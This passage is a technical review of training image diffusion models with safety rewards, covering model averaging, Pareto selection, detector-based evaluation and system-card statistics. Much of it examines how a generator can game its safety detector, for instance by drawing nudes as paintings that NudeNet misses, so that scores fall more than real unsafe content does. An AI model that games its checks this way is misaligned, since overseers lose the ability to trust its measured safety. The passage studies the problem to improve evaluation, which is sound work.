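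Rame and colleagues ran their image experiments on a diffusion model with 2.2 billion parameters, using three separate rewards. Two were aesthetic predictors: "ava", trained on 250,000 rated images, and "cafe", trained on 3,500 real-life and manga images. The third was an NSFW detector that compares a picture's CLIP embedding with those of a list of unsafe words. For each reward, they generated 10,000 pictures from COCO captions, kept the higher-scoring half, and fine-tuned a tenth of the model's weights on the denoising loss, weighted by the reward. They did this once, without generating new pictures during fine-tuning. This is the reward-weighted method described at the start, not a policy gradient.

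For the two aesthetic rewards, averaging the models in varying proportions gave a better trade-off curve than training on weighted sums of the rewards. Mixing 10% or 20% of the "cafe" model into the "ava" model even improved the "ava" score.

When Rame and colleagues added the NSFW model, the average of the three models scored lower than a single model trained on the combined rewards. They suspect the safety reward was too different from the other two. Their detector flagged low-quality pictures less often, so training on it may have moved the weights towards worse pictures while the aesthetic rewards moved them towards better ones. They suggest training on all three rewards together first, then specialising from that model and averaging the results.

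This is only weak evidence about safety. COCO captions describe everyday scenes, so nearly all of the 10,000 pictures were probably safe already. Keeping the half with the better NSFW scores would then mostly separate harmless pictures from other harmless ones. The test prompts also came from COCO. The trade-off curve covers only the two aesthetic rewards. For safety, the appendix has a single comparison of the three scores, so readers can't tell how much aesthetic quality would be lost with each reduction in unsafe content.

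If averaging did work for safety, a developer could use it to apply a limit. They could generate 3,000 pictures at each of eleven settings between the safe model and the beautiful one, discard the settings with too many unsafe pictures, and choose the remaining setting with the most attractive pictures. At an unsafe rate of 5%, the standard error of the measured rate would be about 0.4 percentage points. Users should get only the chosen averaged model, because anyone with the separate weights could set the coefficient for safety to zero.

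Khalafi and colleagues combine fine-tuned models another way, by mixing their predictions at each denoising step. They choose the proportions that minimise the mixture's largest KL divergence from any of the models. With five models trained on different quality rewards, equal proportions lowered some rewards by up to 30%, and the chosen proportions did better on all five. None of the rewards concerned safety. Minimising that divergence would also be the wrong target for safety, because a model halfway between a safe model and one that makes beautiful pictures could have almost any rate of unsafe pictures.

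### Why Pareto methods don't put safety first

Some trainers avoid weights by comparing pictures on every score at once. One picture dominates another if it is at least as good on all the scores and better on at least one. Pictures that no other picture dominates are called Pareto-optimal. Parrot (2024) uses this test to choose which pictures to learn from in reinforcement learning. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) proposes moving whole batches towards the Pareto-optimal set. It describes Parrot and its successors CaPO and BalancedPO as attempts to improve prompt matching and human preference together, and doesn't mention safety as one of their goals. *POCA* (2026) applies Pareto sorting to pictures that contain written text, and reports better aesthetics and instruction-following.

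Adding a safety score to such a method would not be enough to exclude unsafe pictures. In the invented group of four pictures, each picture is more beautiful but less safe than the next, so none dominates another and all four are Pareto-optimal. The method keeps the least safe picture because it is also the most beautiful. It could also keep a picture of an empty room because it is the safest in its group. As a trainer adds more scores, more pictures pass the test.

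A trainer could restore safety's priority by removing every picture that exceeds a safety limit before comparing the rest. If the whole group exceeds the limit, no pictures remain to compare, so the trainer needs a continuous unsafe score to tell which ones are less unsafe.

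## How can one tell that the images became safer, and not only the score?

A limit or penalty on the unsafe score is only as good as the detector that measures it. If a nudity detector misses most painted nudes, a generator can raise its reward by drawing clothed people or by drawing nudes as paintings. A test with the same detector counts both as successes. Using the lower score as evidence that training worked is then circular, because the generator was trained to lower that score.

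People can break the circle by looking at pictures, including pictures that the detector passed. Let $f$ be the share of pictures the detector flags, $p_f$ the share of flagged pictures that people judge unsafe, and $p_n$ the share of unflagged pictures that they judge unsafe. The true unsafe share is

$$u=f\,p_f+(1-f)\,p_n$$

Here is an invented case in which the generator has partly learned what the detector misses:

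| | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures flagged | 40 | 5 |
| Unsafe among flagged pictures | 85 | 50 |
| Unsafe among unflagged pictures | 10 | 15 |
| True unsafe share | 40 | 17 |

The share of pictures the detector flags falls by 88%, but the share that is actually unsafe falls by only 58%. The generator did become safer, though by much less than the drop in flagged pictures would indicate.

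### Inspecting only the flagged pictures

ShieldDiff used NudeNet both to compute its reward and to measure its test results. Han and colleagues report only one human check, in which they inspected the flagged pictures from one attack test and found that all were false alarms. The test used SneakyPrompt, a program that searches for rewordings of explicit prompts that still produce nudity. NudeNet flagged 3.3% of ShieldDiff's pictures, compared with 6.8% for Safe Latent Diffusion and 18.7% for SafeGen.

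They report no such inspection for the other two methods, whose figures may also include false alarms. The fair comparison is therefore 3.3% against 6.8%, not zero against 6.8%. The inspection also covers only the flagged pictures, so it can lower the estimate of nudity but not raise it.

Finding only false alarms among the flagged pictures is evidence that little nudity was missed only if NudeNet still works well on this model's pictures. If NudeNet catches 70% of nude pictures, the chance that it misses all of five nude ones is $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%, so finding only false alarms would mean that the model had drawn very few nudes. But if the model has learned to draw nudes that NudeNet catches only 1% of the time, the chance that it misses all of 50 such pictures is about 61%. Checking a few hundred unflagged pictures would probably show which case applies, which the flagged ones can't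 do.

### Testing with a different detector

A held-out detector, one that played no part in the training reward, is much cheaper than human labels. The three main studies differ in how independent their tests are:

| Method | Source of the safety reward | Detectors used in testing | Human check reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldDiff | NudeNet | NudeNet | Flagged pictures from one test |
| Controller for a frozen generator | NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service | The same two, and Q16 | None |
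| Shifted text target | HPSv2, a CLIP-based preference model | NudeNet and Q16 | None |

Han and Lee, who built the controller, give these shares of pictures that Q16 judged inappropriate:

| Method | SD 1.5, I2P | SD 1.5, adversarial | SD 2.0, I2P | SD 2.0, adversarial | SD 3.0, I2P | SD 3.0, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
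| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SAFREE | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Controller | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

If the controller had mainly exploited errors in its training detectors, its lead over SAFREE should shrink under Q16. The lead grew in four of the six comparisons and shrank slightly in one. In the sixth, which used the I2P prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.0, the two methods tied under both tests. Taken at face value, these results are good evidence against serious overfitting.

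However, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, the paper reports 24 rates for the original generators and the five rival methods, and every one is exactly 0.02 higher under Q16 than under the training detectors. This is odd because Han and Lee describe Q16 as structurally independent of those detectors, and the gap between independent detectors should vary from one method to the next. The paper doesn't comment on the pattern. Han and Lee promise to release their code and the moderation service's scores, which should make it possible to check. Until then, the Q16 table deserves less weight.

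Han and Lee also report that the controller is significantly better than SAFREE on all three generators, but their significance tests use the score that the controller learned to lower, not Q16. The tests compare results across prompts, so they don't show how much the results of a second training run would differ. Han and Lee also chose the interval between checkpoints by comparing unsafe rates on the test prompts, although they didn't pick the interval with the lowest rate.

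Q16 seems able to detect some failures of the training signal. In Han and Lee's attack on the controller and its safety probe together, Q16 flagged 35% of the pictures, compared with 20% on ordinary I2P prompts. The two tests may not have used the same prompts, however.

### Shared errors and false alarms

A second detector can make a generator look safer than it is if it shares the mistakes of the detector used in training. Suppose detectors A and B each catch 80% of unsafe pictures, and a generator trains on A until nearly all its remaining unsafe pictures are ones that A misses. B still catches 80% of those pictures if the two detectors' errors are unrelated, but only 25% if B misses three-quarters of what A misses, and the generator then looks far safer than it is. A developer can measure this overlap before training by running both detectors on labelled pictures and counting how many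 of A's misses B catches.

Shared errors are a particular concern when the reward and the detector used for evaluation both rely on CLIP. *SafeDiffusion-R1* computes its reward from HPSv2's embeddings, so Q16 may well share some of the reward's errors. NudeNet does not use CLIP, so it is the more independent test. Its count of exposed breasts, genitals and buttocks fell from 304 to four, which is probably the strongest held-out result on nudity in the three studies. If NudeNet also supplied the nudity rates used to choose the steering strength, it was not entirely held out, but tuning a single setting leaves little room for overfitting.

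Q16's false alarms distort the comparison too. If Q16 flags a share $q$ of the pictures, catches a share $R$ of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags a share $a$ of the safe ones, the true unsafe share is

$$u=\frac{q-a}{R-a}$$

Schramowski and colleagues estimated a false alarm rate of roughly 9% for Q16. If that rate applies here and Q16 catches 80% of unsafe pictures, the original generator's 43% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 would correspond to a true rate of 48%, and the controller's 20% to 15%. The real reduction would then be 68%, more than the 53% measured with Q16, because false alarms make up a larger share of the controller's total.

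But the correction assumes that Q16 makes errors at the same rate on both sets of pictures. If it detects only half of the controller's remaining unsafe pictures, the true rate is 27% and the reduction is 44%. Human labels on a sample of pictures from each model would show which estimate is closer to the truth.

### Did training on nudity also reduce violence and hate?

*SafeDiffusion-R1* reports that its main model produced less inappropriate content of every kind, even though all the unsafe prompts used in training asked for nudity. The paper presents this as generalisation to harms outside the training data. The table shows the percentage of I2P images judged inappropriate, which the paper says was measured with Q16.

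| Category | Original model | Main model | Variant without safe phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 60.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Shocking | 59.5 | 14.6 | 26.2 |
| Self-harm | 47.9 | 15.9 | 36.8 |
| Violence | 46.3 | 17.3 | 32.0 |
| Hate | 44.2 | 16.0 | 30.7 |
| Illegal activity | 40.0 | 26.0 | 40.4 |
| Harassment | 37.5 | 25.1 | 39.6 |

However, the main model's safe phrases also rule out violence, gore and weapons, so during training even an image for a nudity prompt received a higher reward if it looked peaceful. The fall in violence from 46% to 17% is therefore not clear evidence that learning to avoid nudity teaches a model to avoid violence.

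The variant is a better test of that claim because its descriptive phrases are all sexual. Its rate for violence fell from 46% to 32%, and its rate for hate fell by a similar proportion. Harassment and illegal activity didn't improve. So there may be some transfer, but it is much weaker than the main model's results suggest and doesn't reach every category.

A study that used only NudeNet would have picked the variant as the safer model, because it had fewer detections.

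The baseline figures for the original model may be too high. Schramowski and colleagues flagged 39% of its I2P pictures, counting detections by either Q16 or NudeNet, whereas *SafeDiffusion-R1* gives 48.9% for Q16 alone. The 60% for sexual prompts is even harder to explain. Wu and colleagues measured an average Q16 confidence of 0.26 on such pictures, so at most 52% of them could have scored above 0.5. The baseline may come from an earlier paper that used a different procedure, perhaps one that included NudeNet. If so, some of the apparent improvement is only a change of measurement. Comparing the main model with the variant avoids this problem if the developers measured both in the same way.

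### Safer or just blander?

Another explanation is that the generator learned to draw calmer, plainer pictures of everything. The reward favoured "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and most of the training prompts described simple arrangements of objects. Many I2P prompts sound harmless but produce disturbing pictures through their mood or style. A model that draws a plain portrait for these prompts would score well on Q16 without learning anything specific about violence.

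The variant's results suggest that blandness is not the whole explanation, at least for that model. A general loss of drama should have lowered all seven rates, but two stayed about the same. The main model improved in every category, so its results fit either explanation or a mixture of the two.

The usual quality measures reveal a complete collapse, such as the one in the run that multiplied the CLIP score by −1. Milder losses, such as blander images, are harder to see with these measures.

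FID mixes a change of style with a loss of variety. With a single feature, where the real pictures have mean $\mu_r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$ and the generated ones have $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$, it reduces to

$$\mathrm{FID}=(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

If $\sigma_r=1$, a generator gets an FID of 0.09 if it loses 30% of its variety, or if it keeps all its variety but shifts the mean by 0.3. The increase in FID from 37 to 52 in *SafeDiffusion-R1* could come from either kind of change. Reporting the two terms separately would help tell them apart, as would measuring how much the images for one prompt differ from each other. The choice of captions also matters, because COCO captions describe kitchens, buses and people on skateboards, so a model could lose much of its ability to draw a battle or a thunderstorm with little effect on its FID.

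The CLIP score has a similar weakness. An image of a boxing match in which nobody throws a punch still shows two boxers and a ring, so it may get almost as high a score for the prompt as an image of a real fight.

GenEval is even less useful for detecting blandness because it checks the number, colour and position of ordinary objects. A plain picture with a clear view of each object is ideal for that test, so a shift towards plainness could raise the score. In the main model, accuracy rose from 3.0% to 9.8% on position and from 5.8% to 10.5% on assigning colours to two objects. These gains show that the model didn't get worse at composition, but GenEval doesn't test whether it can still draw a frightened face.

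A direct test would use prompts for dramatic but acceptable scenes, such as a boxing match, a surgeon at work, a protest march or a horror film poster without blood. Raters would judge whether each picture has the requested action and mood. If the model has learned to avoid violence specifically, these pictures should change little.

### A sounder test

A trainer should choose the held-out detector before training starts and use it only once, on prompts that were not used to choose settings or checkpoints. It should also belong to a different family from the detector in the reward. If the reward is based on CLIP, the trainer could use a body-part detector for nudity and a recent vision-language model for other harms, after checking how much their errors overlap with those of the reward.

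The human labels should cover both flagged and unflagged pictures, because the formula for $u$ uses both rates. Most of the labels should be for unflagged pictures, which are the large majority after training. With 600 labels and 2% of them unsafe, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points. Raters should see the pictures in random order, without knowing which model generated them or whether the detector flagged them. They could also record whether each picture shows the harmless parts of the prompt, which would catch mosaics, empty rooms and irrelevant portraits that count as safe.

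Testing harmless prompts close to the boundary, such as requests for swimmers, breastfeeding mothers, classical statues or medical illustrations, would show what users lose. Han and colleagues present four prompts that contain no explicit request, one of which even specifies "no nudity". SafeGen masked all four pictures. Four selected prompts show that the problem exists, but estimating a rate would take a few hundred.

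The trainer should also repeat the training with different random seeds. Suppose three runs leave 12%, 15% and 21% of the pictures unsafe. The average is 16%, but the 95% confidence interval extends about 11 points either way. With five runs and the same spread, it extends about 6 points. Methods in this literature often differ by only two or three points, and detecting such differences requires more than five runs or results that vary much less between runs.

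### Comparing training with a filter

Training has to be worth more than simply filtering the original generator's pictures. A fair opponent is a filter that uses the same detector as the reward and draws a new picture whenever it rejects one, since both systems then always return something. Suppose 40% of the original pictures are unsafe, and the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the safe ones. The share of unsafe pictures among those that pass is

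$$\frac{0.4\times0.1}{0.4\times0.1+0.6\times0.95}\approx6.6\%$$

The filter needs about 1.6 attempts per picture on average. A trained generator that leaves 10% of its pictures unsafe would be faster but less safe. The filter does much worse on prompts that nearly always produce unsafe pictures, as in the earlier example where 96 of 100 were unsafe, so the comparison should separate hard prompts from easy ones.

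The two systems should also fail equally often on harmless requests. The tester can adjust the filter's threshold until raters find that both systems fail on the same share of the boundary prompts, and then compare their unsafe rates. If the filter refuses a request instead of generating another image, the refusal should count as a failure.

In ShieldDiff's main results, Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker removed less nudity than ShieldDiff on all three sets of prompts. But the checker uses a different detector from NudeNet, the one in ShieldDiff's reward, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of training from the benefit of using NudeNet. Han and colleagues also don't report how many harmless pictures the checker blocked.

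OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows why it matters to test the generator and the filter together. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts to provoke policy violations and used an automated grader to judge the pictures. In the ordinary mode, 22.0% of the pictures violated policy, compared with 6.7% in the thinking mode, where the model reasons before it draws and has learned to turn unsafe requests into safe ones. But OpenAI's prompt and image filters together caught 96.1% of the violations in the ordinary mode and only 87.5% in the thinking mode. Violations that escaped the filters therefore made up almost the same share of all pictures in both modes, at 0.87% and 0.84%.

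A plausible reason is that the safer mode avoids the obvious violations, so those that remain are harder for the filters to catch. If a reward-trained generator had the same effect, its lower unsafe rate would overstate the reduction in unsafe content that reaches users through a filter. Users would still benefit from fewer refusals. The filters caught violations in about 21% of pictures in the ordinary mode and about 6% in the thinking mode. The card doesn't include the number of acceptable pictures they blocked by mistake.

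OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports outcomes more usefully by dividing them into safe pictures, blocked requests and unsafe pictures that users would have seen. For the Sunburst model, 83.1% of violent prompts led to safe pictures, 16.3% were blocked and 0.64% led to unsafe pictures. For sexual prompts, the figures were 10.4%, 89.1% and 0.52%. Unsafe pictures were rare for both kinds of prompt, but almost all the protection against sexual content came from blocking, which a single "safe" percentage would not show.

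OpenAI compared the new models with the old one on the same prompts using McNemar's test, which ignores every prompt where both models have the same outcome. If only the old model fails on 10 prompts and only the new one fails on 4, the test calculates how often 14 fair coin tosses would come out at least as unevenly. That happens about 18% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance. None of OpenAI's reductions in unsafe pictures shown to users reached statistical significance. For sexual prompts, the percentages are consistent with a fall from four unsafe pictures to one across 193 prompts. Studies of safety rewards could use the same test, but it wouldn't replace repeated training runs. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated labels may contain errors, so its figures don't replace human labels.

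### How far the results reach

Most of the generators tested with safety rewards are versions of Stable Diffusion. In *FlowErase-RL*, FID worsened on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but not on the newer FLUX.1 Schnell, so results from an old Stable Diffusion model may overstate how much quality a newer model would lose.

Detector errors may also change with newer generators. These produce more realistic pictures, which could make NudeNet more accurate, because it was trained on real images. They can also imitate more styles, which gives training more ways to arrive at a style that the detector misclassifies.

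It is unclear whether companies use similar methods to train the most widely used image generators. Neither of OpenAI's two cards mentions a safety reward for the image generator. The Images 2.0 card describes safety training for how the thinking model handles requests, and the Images 2.5 card says that OpenAI uses safety classifiers to reduce harmful material in the training data. Both cards describe detectors that block prompts and pictures. The cards summarize safeguards and don't fully describe training, so OpenAI could use such a reward without mentioning it there. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a later card for ChatGPT Images 2.6, so these two cards don't cover the company's newest image model.
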